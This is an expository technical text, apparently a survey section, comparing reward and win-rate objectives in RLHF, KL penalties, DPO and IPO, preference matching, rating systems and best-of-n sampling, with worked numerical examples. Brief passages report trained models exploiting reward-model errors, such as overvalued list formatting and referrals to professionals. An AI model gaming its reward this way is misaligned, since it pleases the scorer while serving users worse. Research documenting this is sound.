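The disagreement is small when rewards are close together. *Distortion of AI Alignment* bounds the logistic curve between two straight lines. For reward leads between 0 and 1, the chance of winning exceeds one half by 0.231 to 0.25 times the lead, so win rate is almost proportional to reward. For leads up to 5, the lower multiplier falls to 0.099. The rewards in the B and M example span only 2.2 units, which helps explain why B's advantage over M is slight.

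Playing safe also has a limit, because win rate can hardly fall further once a response is already very likely to lose. Against an opponent with reward 0, a response with reward −5 wins 0.7% of the time and one with reward −50 practically never wins. Suppose a policy returns a response with reward 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and one with reward −50 in the other. Its expected reward is 1.48, and it wins 87% of the time against the same opponent. A policy that always returns a response with reward 1.5 has a slightly higher expected reward but wins only 82% of the time.

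Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to average win rate because two policies can have the same average even if one occasionally produces catastrophic responses. They replace the average with a measure of risk that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results with no statistically significant fall in ordinary win rate. However, their main version applies the measure to the opponent's possible responses, so a policy that rarely gives a response with reward −50 would still lose, at most, the comparisons in which that response appears. Penalising such a response more heavily would require applying the measure to the policy's own responses, or basing the objective on something other than the chance of winning.

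### Dividing effort between prompts

The same conflict can arise for a policy that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, because one network has to answer every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe the available models as those that the network can represent and that are close enough to the pretrained one, so a developer can choose only among certain combinations of answers to different prompts.

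Suppose that two prompts are equally common and the opponent's answer to each has reward 0. The model's answers have rewards 3 and 0, and the model has only enough capacity to raise either the first reward to 5 or the second to 1.

| | Rewards on the two prompts | Expected reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 and 0 | 1.5 | 72.6% |
| Improve the strong answer | 5 and 0 | 2.5 | 74.7% |
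| Improve the weak answer | 3 and 1 | 2.0 | 84.2% |

On the first prompt, increasing the reward lead from 3 to 5 raises the chance of winning by 4 percentage points. On the second, increasing it from 0 to 1 raises the chance by 23 points. The first improvement therefore adds more to expected reward but less to the win rate.

Win rate rises most when the model improves answers that are in close contests, and these aren't always its weakest. Moving from 5 behind to 3 behind also adds only 4 points, so a prompt on which the model is far behind counts for as little as one on which it is far ahead.

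Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose an objective that does favour improving the weakest answers. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and maximise the average of ln σ(r − r_ref), the log probability that the policy's response beats the reference answer. The next table shows how fast each objective rises with the reward.

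| Lead over the reference answer | Reward | Chance of winning | Logarithm of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

All three objectives rank the responses to a single prompt in the same order, but they differ in how much they value improvements on different prompts. The logarithm of the chance of winning behaves almost like reward when a response scores below the reference answer, and almost like the chance of winning itself when the response scores far above it.

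Wang and colleagues argue that reward gives too much weight to answers that are already good. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference answer from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 units of reward, as much as raising it from 50% to about 91%. If the reference answer is good, a person may hardly notice the first improvement. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons may not detect it reliably either.

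They tested this by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference value for each prompt was an estimate of the reward that 85% of the starting model's responses would fall below. For harmlessness, it was the reward of a stock refusal. They compared models that had moved about equally far from the starting model. Training on the logarithm produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards than training on the reward itself, and higher win rates against the starting model at every distance. The experiment doesn't isolate the trade-off between prompts, because the new objective also reduced the model's use of shortcuts that the reward model overvalued, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

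The choice of reference answer also mattered. Using a reference value of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using ordinary reward. The free constant in the rewards can differ between prompts, so a reward of 0 can correspond to different levels of answer quality for different prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum make a more basic objection that applies to both win rate and expected reward. A record of which response won does not show how much the improvement matters. Their proof takes two models that differ on two prompts, where each model is better on one of them. Two developers could agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt is more important. Their comparisons would be identical, so any training method that uses only these comparisons would select the same model for both developers, and one would get the wrong model.

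Under Bradley-Terry, the proportion of votes each response gets in repeated comparisons determines the reward gap between them. Whitfill and Slocum point out that this proportion measures how much people agree, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. For example, nearly everyone might prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. If the proportions are equal in both cases, so are the reward gaps. Most datasets also have only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the proportion can't be observed directly.

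One experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 validation examples fell during training, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher at the end than at the start. This is consistent with a trade-off between prompts, although noisy labels or poor generalisation could also raise the loss on some of them.

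Another experiment tested the trade-off more directly. The only permitted policies were blends of two models that differed on three prompts, so people could judge each model as a whole. The same people also compared the responses to each prompt, choosing the better one and stating how much they would pay for the improvement. DPO, which used only the choices, gave more weight to the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, while a version that used the stated payments did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 33% and 92% respectively. Since the same people stated the payments and judged the whole models, the experiment shows that the payments captured their own priorities, but not whether other users share them.

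An appendix to the same paper shows what follows if a developer's priorities are consistent. Suppose the developer can compare any two models, and the resulting preferences are transitive and continuous. Suppose also that mixing two models with a third, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the developer prefers. Then each prompt and response must have a number such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total, weighted by how often it gives each response. Expected reward has this form. So does win rate against a fixed opponent, where each response's number is its chance of winning. The theorem therefore supports maximising an average, but it does not determine whether to average log-odds, probabilities or something else.

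### Reward and win rate as chances of beating a benchmark

A result from decision theory clarifies how the two goals are related. Economists usually describe attitudes to risk with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value, and assume that people choose the gamble with the highest average utility. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that the same choices can be described entirely with probabilities.

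Let U be continuous and increasing, and scale it to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A function like this is also the cumulative distribution function of some random quantity V, so U(x) is the probability that V is at most x. If X is the outcome of a gamble and V is independent of it, then

E[U(X)] = E[Pr(V ≤ X | X)] = Pr(X ≥ V),

where E means the average. The expected utility of a gamble is the probability that it does at least as well as a random benchmark V.

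A win rate is the chance that a response's reward exceeds a benchmark, which is the opponent's reward plus noise in the judgment. The function σ is the cumulative distribution function of the logistic distribution, so the chance that y beats y′ is the chance that r(y) exceeds the sum of r(y′) and an error drawn from that distribution. If the opponent is random, the benchmark includes that randomness too. Maximising win rate against a fixed opponent is therefore ordinary expected-utility maximisation, with an increasing function of reward as the utility.

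If rewards lie in a limited range, maximising expected reward also maximises the chance of beating a benchmark V that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. This V corresponds to a straight-line utility. In the running example, where the range is 0 to 2.197, always returning B beats V 31.5% of the time and M beats it 33.3% of the time, so M is better, as it is on expected reward. If the benchmark is instead B's reward plus logistic noise, always returning B is slightly better, winning 50% of the time compared with 49.5% for M.

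The shape of the benchmark determines the attitude to risk. Castagnoli and Li Calzi observe that a concave utility corresponds to a pessimistic benchmark, in which poor outcomes are the most likely. A benchmark with a single peak gives an S-shaped utility, convex below the peak and concave above it. They suppose that the benchmark peaks near a person's current wealth, and use this to explain why people in experiments avoid risks with gains but accept them with losses. When a policy faces an opponent with one fixed response, the peak is at that response's reward.

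Castagnoli and Li Calzi say that none of their interpretations of V seems completely convincing. In a contest between language models, V has a literal interpretation because it represents the answer that the judge sees beside the policy's own.

The equivalence holds only if the benchmark is the same for every gamble. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) later characterised standard expected utility as the case in which the benchmark is independent of the options. If two policies compete directly, each is the other's benchmark, so the benchmark changes from contest to contest, and the results need not agree with any utility function.

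### Policies that beat one another in a circle

Under Bradley-Terry, single responses cannot form a cycle, but random policies can. Let each of three policies return three responses equally often, with these rewards:

- P returns 2, 4 or 9.
- Q returns 1, 6 or 8.
- R returns 3, 5 or 7.

All three have an expected reward of 5. To find the chance that P beats Q, we apply σ to the nine possible reward gaps and average the results. The same calculation for the other pairs gives

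P beats Q with probability 0.503,

Q beats R with probability 0.530,

R beats P with probability 0.530.

No single score per policy can rank P above Q, Q above R and R above P. All three have the same expected reward. A policy can even lose to one with a lower expected reward. If we add 0.1 to each of P's rewards, P's average rises to 5.1, but R still beats it more than half the time.

These rewards are the numbers on a known set of three dice, each of which rolls higher than the next five times in nine. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are closer to one half because a judge sometimes prefers the response with the lower reward. If we halve all nine rewards, this happens more often and the cycle disappears. P then beats Q only 49.1% of the time, while Q still beats R and R still beats P, so Q beats both of the others. Cycles of this kind therefore need large differences in reward.

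The cycle also disappears if all three policies face the same opponent. Against an opponent that uses P, Q and R equally often, the win rates are 0.491 for P, 0.509 for Q and 0.500 for R, so Q comes first. A different opponent may change the order, but ranking the policies by win rate against any single opponent never produces a cycle.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) considers a similar rule for gambles, in which people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome. Their preferences between lotteries can form cycles even though their preferences between sure outcomes are transitive, an effect known as the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Brandl and Brandt represent preferences under this rule with Peter Fishburn's theory, which gives a value to each pair of lotteries instead of each lottery. Win rate fits this theory if the value of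 a pair is the first policy's chance of winning minus one half. The theory reduces to ordinary expected utility when the value of every pair is the difference between the two lotteries' separate utilities. This is true of expected log-odds under Bradley-Terry, but generally not of win rate.

Brandl and Brandt argue that people can choose consistently without transitive preferences, because the minimax theorem guarantees a most-preferred option whenever the set of available lotteries is closed and includes every mixture of its members. For P, Q and R, that option is to use P about 48% of the time, Q about 48% and R about 4%. No mixture of the three policies beats this one more than half the time. A developer who must release just one of the three cannot use this mixture, and whichever policy they release will lose to one of the others. An unrestricted policy could always return the response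 with reward 9, which beats all three.

### The limits of one rating per model

One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points, but a policy's average reward converts directly into a rating only when its responses are fixed rather than random. For example, a policy that is equally likely to get a reward of 4 or −1 has an average lead of 1.5 over an opponent with reward 0. That lead equals 261 Elo points, which would imply a win rate of 82%, but the policy's actual win rate is 63%, equivalent to a lead of only 89 points.

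Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. In their example, as with responses a, b and c in the previous section, the first player narrowly beats the other two, and the second almost always beats the third. In some such cases, the best-fitting Elo ratings put the second player above the first.

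Random policies can produce this pattern even if Bradley-Terry holds for every pair of responses. Suppose policy a returns a response with reward 20 in 51% of cases and one with reward −20 in the rest, while b always returns a response with reward 4.6 and c always returns one with reward 0. Policy a beats both b and c 51% of the time, since it almost always wins when it returns its good response, and b beats c 99% of the time. Elo ratings that give each pair equal weight would predict that b beats a about two-thirds of the time, but b wins only 49% of the time. Policy b also has the higher expected reward, 4.6 compared with 0.4 for a.

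Bertrand and colleagues propose to give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v, so that player i beats player j with probability

σ( v_i v_j (u_i − u_j) ).

If all consistencies are positive, the stronger player always wins more than half the time. A player with low consistency has win rates closer to one half against every opponent. For a, b and c, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of about 0.013, 3.03 and 1.52 reproduce all three win rates. Player a has a very low consistency because its responses are either excellent or terrible. If every player has a consistency of 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

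To test the method, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results in tables of contests between game-playing programs and predicted them from the rest. Their method had a smaller average error than Elo across the games, with the largest improvements in games known for cycles, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker. They also examined more than 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Among pairs of chess players who had played each other more than 80 times, all the fitted consistencies were positive, so the fitted ratings contained no cycle. StarCraft II appeared less transitive, even among pairs who had played each other more than 200 times.

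Ratings can also depend on which other players take part. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding near-copies of one agent can quickly increase the errors in Elo's predictions. In the example of a, b and c, extra copies of c would give b many more easy wins and so raise b's rating relative to a's, although a would still beat b 51% of the time.

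## What changes when the model must stay close to its starting point?

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, and with it the best policy spreads its probability over multiple responses. Maximising reward therefore generally leads to a different policy from maximising win rate. An exact formula for the best policy shows how much the two differ.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt and let f(y) be any score for a response, such as its reward or its win rate against some opponent. We want the policy that maximises

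Σ π(y) f(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(f(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(f(y)/τ).

We multiply each reference probability by e^(f(y)/τ), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Azar and colleagues include a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives f(y) = τ ln [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

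τ ln Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest only when π = π*, so π* is the only maximiser.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · e^((f(y) − f(y′))/τ).

The best response may therefore remain rare if the reference policy seldom gives it. Suppose the reference policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their strengths are 1, 2 and 9. Training on reward with τ = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08, so C is still the least common response. With τ = 0.25, C's probability rises to 0.97.

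When the score is a Bradley-Terry reward, e raised to the reward gap between y and y′ equals the odds that a judge prefers y to y′. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to calculate the best policy's odds from the proportion of raters who prefer each response. For Google's Gemma 7B IT model, the best policy would give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one in 67% to 100% of pairs, depending on τ. The actual model did so in only 40%. Preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their probability, but adjusting for length raised the figure only to 54%. Training can therefore end far from the best policy that the formula describes.

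The strength τ has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling both τ and every score leaves the policy unchanged. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) applies this to noisy judgments and shows that the effective coefficient in DPO is the penalty strength divided by the scale of the judges' noise.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that some recent methods for training models on reasoning tasks drop the penalty to allow larger changes to the model.

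### Reward and win rate with the same penalty

Suppose that the reference policy and the opponent both return A, B and C equally often. The rewards are 0, 0.693 and 2.197, and the win rates are 0.311, 0.449 and 0.739. Putting each set of scores into the formula gives these policies:

| Score and penalty strength | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, τ = 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.377 |
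| Win rate, τ = 1 | 0.272 | 0.312 | 0.417 | 0.016 |
| Win rate, τ = 0.195 | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.748 | 0.374 |

With τ = 1, training on win rate hardly moves the policy. Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the penalised policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), or 2.72 when τ = 1. Training on reward can change the odds by more, because the gap between two rewards has no upper limit.

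Most of this difference arises because the gap in win rate is smaller than the gap in reward. C's reward exceeds A's by 2.197, while its win rate exceeds A's by 0.428, about a fifth as much. Reducing τ to about a fifth of its value compensates for this, and the resulting policy is almost identical to the one obtained by maximising reward with the original τ.

However, a single τ normally applies to every prompt, and the correction needed varies between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two responses, with rewards 0.4 apart on the first prompt and 4 apart on the second, and the reference policy and opponent are again uniform. The win rates then differ by 0.099 on the first prompt and 0.482 on the second. To match the policy that training on reward produces with τ = 1, training on win rate needs τ = 0.247 on the first prompt and τ = 0.121 on the second. With any shared τ, training on win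 rate moves the policy more on the closely matched pair, relative to the other pair, than training on reward does.

Matrenok and colleagues describe a similar effect when a model trains to solve a problem at least once in k attempts. The best policy is the same as for an ordinary success rate, but with the penalty strength changed from τ to τ/(k(1 − p)^(k−1)), where p is that policy's chance of success in one attempt. With four attempts, the penalty is 250 times as strong on a problem where p is 90%, and about a third as strong where p is 10%.

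Using win rate as the score does have one practical advantage, which is that a given τ can have the same effect on every prompt. With reward as the score, the effect depends on how widely the rewards for each prompt are spread. Suppose that rewards vary continuously, the opponent is the reference policy and the judge always chooses the response with the higher reward. A response's win rate is then its rank among the reference policy's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the fact that these ranks are evenly spread for responses drawn from the reference policy, which makes the total Z equal to τ(e^(1/τ) − 1) for every prompt, whatever the rewards. The best policy therefore beats the reference policy 58% of the time when τ = 1 and 90% of the time when τ = 0.1. The formula for Z assumes a judge who never errs, so it does not carry over directly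 to Bradley-Terry judges.

### Differences that a new penalty strength cannot remove

Changing the penalty strength τ rescales every gap between responses by the same factor, which leaves the ratios between gaps unchanged. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 3 and 6, and the opponent always gives the weakest one. Their win rates are 0.500, 0.953 and 0.998. The rewards are equally spaced, but the first gap in win rate is about ten times the second. With a uniform reference policy, training on reward makes the best response e^(3/τ) times as likely as the second best, while training on win rate makes it only e^(0.045/τ) times as likely. No choice of τ can make the two policies match, except approximately, when the penalty is so weak that both almost always give the best response or so strong that both stay close to the reference policy.

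To compare the objectives fairly, we can choose a τ for each so that both policies are equally far from the reference policy. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the best policy under a penalty has the highest score of all policies no further from the reference. Both policies below have a KL divergence of 0.43 from the reference.

| Score | Reward 0 | Reward 3 | Reward 6 | Expected reward | Win rate |
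|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, τ = 2.16 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.762 | 5.14 | 96.5% |
| Win rate, τ = 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.367 | 0.631 | 4.89 | 98.0% |

Training on win rate almost eliminates the weakest response, which would only tie with the opponent. It does less to replace the second-best response, which already beats the opponent 95% of the time. This lowers expected reward by a quarter of a unit.

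A different opponent changes this pattern. If the opponent always gives the middle response, the three win rates are 0.047, 0.500 and 0.953. The steps are then equal, as they are for reward, and dividing τ by about 6.6 in the win-rate objective makes the two policies identical. If the opponent always gives the best response, the step from the middle response to the best is ten times the step from the worst to the middle, so win rate favours the best response more heavily than reward does. The policy from reward is the same in all three cases, because changing the opponent only adds a constant to the expected log-odds.

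The opponent therefore determines the win rates, while the reference policy determines the probabilities that the formula multiplies. Developers often use the same model for both, but *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses them as separate choices.

As τ approaches zero, both objectives lead to the same response, as long as the reference policy gives the best response some probability. The response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate, so e^(gap/τ) grows without limit for either score. But the two objectives can approach that response at very different rates as τ falls. In the example with the weakest opponent, making the best response 99 times as likely as the second best requires τ = 0.65 with reward and τ = 0.0098 with win rate.

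### Azar and colleagues' family of objectives

Reward and win rate belong to the family of objectives that Azar and colleagues call ΨPO. Its general form is

average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the opponent and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The best policy again follows from the formula, with f(y) equal to the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over the opponent's responses. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds give the objective of RLHF. Leaving the probability unchanged gives win rate minus the penalty, which Azar and colleagues call identity preference optimisation, or IPO.

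Their main objection to log-odds concerns preferences that appear certain. If judges always prefer y₁ to y₂, the log-odds are infinite and the best policy never returns y₂, however large τ is. With win rate, the same preference has only a limited effect. The next table gives the probability of y₁ when these are the only two responses and the reference policy and opponent are both uniform.

| P(y₁ ≻ y₂) | Log-odds, τ = 1 | Log-odds, τ = 10 | Win rate, τ = 1 | Win rate, τ = 10 |
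|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 0.799 | 0.622 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

The penalty weakens slowly as the preference becomes stronger, and fails completely only when the preference is certain. Even at odds of a million to one, with τ = 10, the model still chooses y₂ 20% of the time. The problem would therefore be rare if developers knew the true preference probabilities, but they usually have only one judgment for each pair, which always gives an observed frequency of 0 or 1.

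Chen and colleagues distinguish a preference that really is certain from one person's vote. If the preference is certain, an infinite ratio between the two probabilities is the correct solution to the penalised objective. When the only evidence is a single vote, the preference needs to be estimated better, for example from more judgments. On this view, much of the problem lies in the estimate, and log-odds make it worse by turning a small error in a probability near 1 into a very large error in the score. A bounded function such as win rate limits the effect of these errors without requiring more data.

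Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF suffers less from this problem than DPO in practice. Real reward models underfit unanimous votes, partly because developers regularise them, so the reward gaps stay finite. If the learned gap between y₁ and y₂ is only 3 and τ = 10, the policy returns y₁ 57% of the time, even though every recorded vote was for y₁. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. How far an RLHF policy moves therefore depends on both τ and how closely the reward model fits the votes.

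They tested these claims on small problems with no prompt and only a few possible responses. In the first, the responses were a, b and c, and the data contained three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They trained a policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO ended up always returning a for every τ they tried. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy when τ was larger. By the formula, its best policy for τ = 1 returns a, b and c about 45%, 32% and 23% of the time.

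Conversely, when a response had never won a comparison, DPO pushed its probability to zero whatever the value of τ, while IPO reduced it by an amount that depended on τ. Azar and colleagues expect this case to be more common in real data, where the number of possible responses is huge and most appear once or not at all.

A final example used four responses with known preference probabilities that no reward can fit. Response y₄ beats each of the others 75% of the time. Among the other three, y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 75% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 75% of the time. With τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄ and DPO favoured y₁. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference, which counts for much more in log-odds than in probability.

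That explanation fails if the opponent returns all four responses equally often. The expected log-odds are then 0.82 for y₄ and 0.60 for y₁, and both objectives rank y₄ first. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair would also rank y₄ first, because y₄ wins most often, so DPO's choice of y₁ must have come from uneven sampling or incomplete training. The reported effect can still occur with a different opponent. If the opponent returns y₂ 40% of the time and the others 20% each, y₁ has higher expected log-odds than y₄ (1.40 compared with 0.88) but a lower win rate (0.60 compared with 0.70).

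These experiments are good evidence that DPO can override the penalty when the data contain unanimous preferences. They involve no language model, so they do not show how often this happens in a network that generalises from one prompt to another.

### Matching the population's choices

Besides keeping the policy close to a trusted model, the penalty can make the policy reflect how people's choices are divided. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, training on reward gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/12, 2/12 and 9/12. Under Luce's axiom, these are also the probabilities that a judge would choose each response if offered all three.

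Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this a preference-matching policy. They argue that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a model that always gives the first one ignores almost half of them. They want matching for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste, but not for prompts with a single correct answer.

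Matching lowers the win rate. The matching policy beats the uniform opponent 65.5% of the time, while a policy that always returns C beats it 73.9% of the time. When the two policies are compared directly, judges prefer the one that always returns C 58.6% of the time. A developer who wants matching must therefore value it for some reason other than winning comparisons.

Xiao and colleagues looked for every bonus R(π(y)) that produces a matching policy when added to the reward. For a mixture to be optimal, a small shift of probability from one response to another must bring no gain, so

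r(y) + d/dπ [π R(π)]

must have the same value for every response. In a matching policy, r(y) equals ln π(y) plus a constant. The derivative of π R(π) must therefore be −ln π plus a constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants add the same amount to every policy's total, so only −ln π affects the result. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Adding entropy to the expected reward is equivalent to subtracting a KL penalty with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

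Real reference policies are far from uniform. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ by 51% to 49%, but the reference policy gives y₁ 99 times as often as y₂, the policy trained with τ = 1 gives y₁ about 103 times as often. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference almost disappears, preference collapse. They drew two responses to each prompt from the open language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference policy often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward models' preferences were much less extreme. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain the imbalance in the reference policy, because each additional word multiplies a text's probability by another number below 1.

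This makes the evidence for collapse harder to interpret. A long answer can have a tiny probability even if the model often expresses the same opinion in other words. Matching individual texts also gives an opinion more probability just because it can be worded in more ways. If B came in two wordings, each with strength 2, the matching policy would return one of them 4 times in 14, or 29% of the time, instead of 17%.

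A uniform reference policy causes an even bigger problem, because most possible strings of text are nonsense and the entropy bonus rewards spreading probability across them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain entropy bonus, it produced unnatural text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each successive word or word fragment is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest.

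This conditional version reduced the measured mismatch between the policy and the reward model, which the method targets, from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. In the Llama-2-7B run, the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or word fragments), and measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to preserve diversity.

In a game between two policies, changing the payoff function Ψ cannot replace the entropy bonus. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study unpenalised games in which each player's payoff is a function Ψ of the preference probability. Under Bradley-Terry, the Nash policy always returns the best response, whether the payoff is the win rate or its log-odds. They prove that no smooth function that developers could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees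 a unique Nash policy that matches the population's choices.

Entropy is also a poor substitute for the reference policy when the reward model is imperfect. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained three sizes of the Pythia language model to summarise posts, using either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus adjusted for length. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, every model trained with the entropy bonus soon began to exploit errors in the reward model. A lower learning rate helped the smallest and largest models, but the middle one still failed to improve on its starting point. At the lower rate, the smallest model did just as well without the entropy bonus. Entropy rose in the runs that failed. Each setting had only one run, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. The overall pattern is what we would expect if a high-entropy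 policy spreads its probability over responses that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

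## Does best-of-n sampling serve reward or win rate?

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without training the model. For each prompt, a program

1. draws n responses independently from the reference policy,
2. scores each one with a reward model, and
3. returns the response with the highest reward.

Increasing n makes the selection stronger and moves the answers further from the reference policy, so n has a role like that of the penalty strength τ in training. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them.

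Suppose the reference policy returns A, B and C equally often. Best-of-four returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 1/81. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 65/81, or about 80%. It returns B with the remaining probability of 15/81.

### Win rate and KL divergence

Suppose that rewards vary continuously, so that ties never occur, and that the judge always picks the response with the higher reward. To find how often best-of-n beats the reference policy, draw n + 1 responses from the reference policy, give n of them to best-of-n and leave the last one as the opponent's. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-n loses only if the opponent holds the best one, so its win rate is

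1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

For the KL divergence, we use a response's rank u among the reference responses, which is evenly spread from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The reference density is 1, and therefore

KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

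because the last integral equals −1/n. With n = 4, the win rate is 0.80 and the KL divergence is 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

A language model has a finite number of possible responses, and it may draw the same one twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half a win and prove that the formulas for win rate and KL divergence are then upper bounds. Many earlier papers had treated the KL formula as exact. If no response has a probability above δ, the true win rate is at most (n − 1)δ/2 below its bound, and the true KL divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below its bound. With n = 4 and δ = 0.001, these gaps are at most 0.15 percentage points and 0.024 nats.

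The bounds are loose when a few responses are very likely. In the example with A, B and C, best-of-four wins 76.3% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.555. If a model has only two responses, each with probability one half, the win rate never exceeds 75% and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.693, although the formula for the KL divergence grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues saw the same problem with real prompts that have one obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-n look further from the reference policy than it is.

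### What a noisy judge changes

A judge who never errs is a limiting case of Bradley-Terry. Multiplying all rewards by a constant k changes the probability of preferring y to y′ to σ(k(r(y) − r(y′))). As k grows, this probability approaches 1 if y has the higher reward and 0 if it has the lower. In the limit, the win rate depends only on how the responses rank by reward, while the expected reward grows in proportion to k.

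The next table applies best-of-four to reference responses whose Bradley-Terry rewards are spread evenly over ranges of different widths. The selected ranks and the KL divergence of 0.636 are the same in every row.

| Width of the reward range | Gain in expected reward | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 63.3% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 77.6% |
| 100 | 30.0 | 80.0% |

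With a Bradley-Terry judge, best-of-n therefore approaches the upper limit of n/(n + 1) only when most reward gaps are large. If the judge instead picks the worse response at a constant rate e, however large the gap, the win rate is (1 − e)n/(n + 1) + e/(n + 1). An error rate of 10% lowers the win rate of best-of-four from 80% to 74%.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate against the reference policy at a given KL divergence. They define the win rate as the probability that the policy's response has at least as high a reward as the reference policy's, and they assume continuous rewards. Since a response's win rate is here its rank u, the exponential solution for a KL penalty gives the best policy a density proportional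 to e^(cu), where a larger c corresponds to a weaker penalty. Its win rate is

1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c.

Choosing c so that both policies have the same KL divergence gives this comparison.

| n | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

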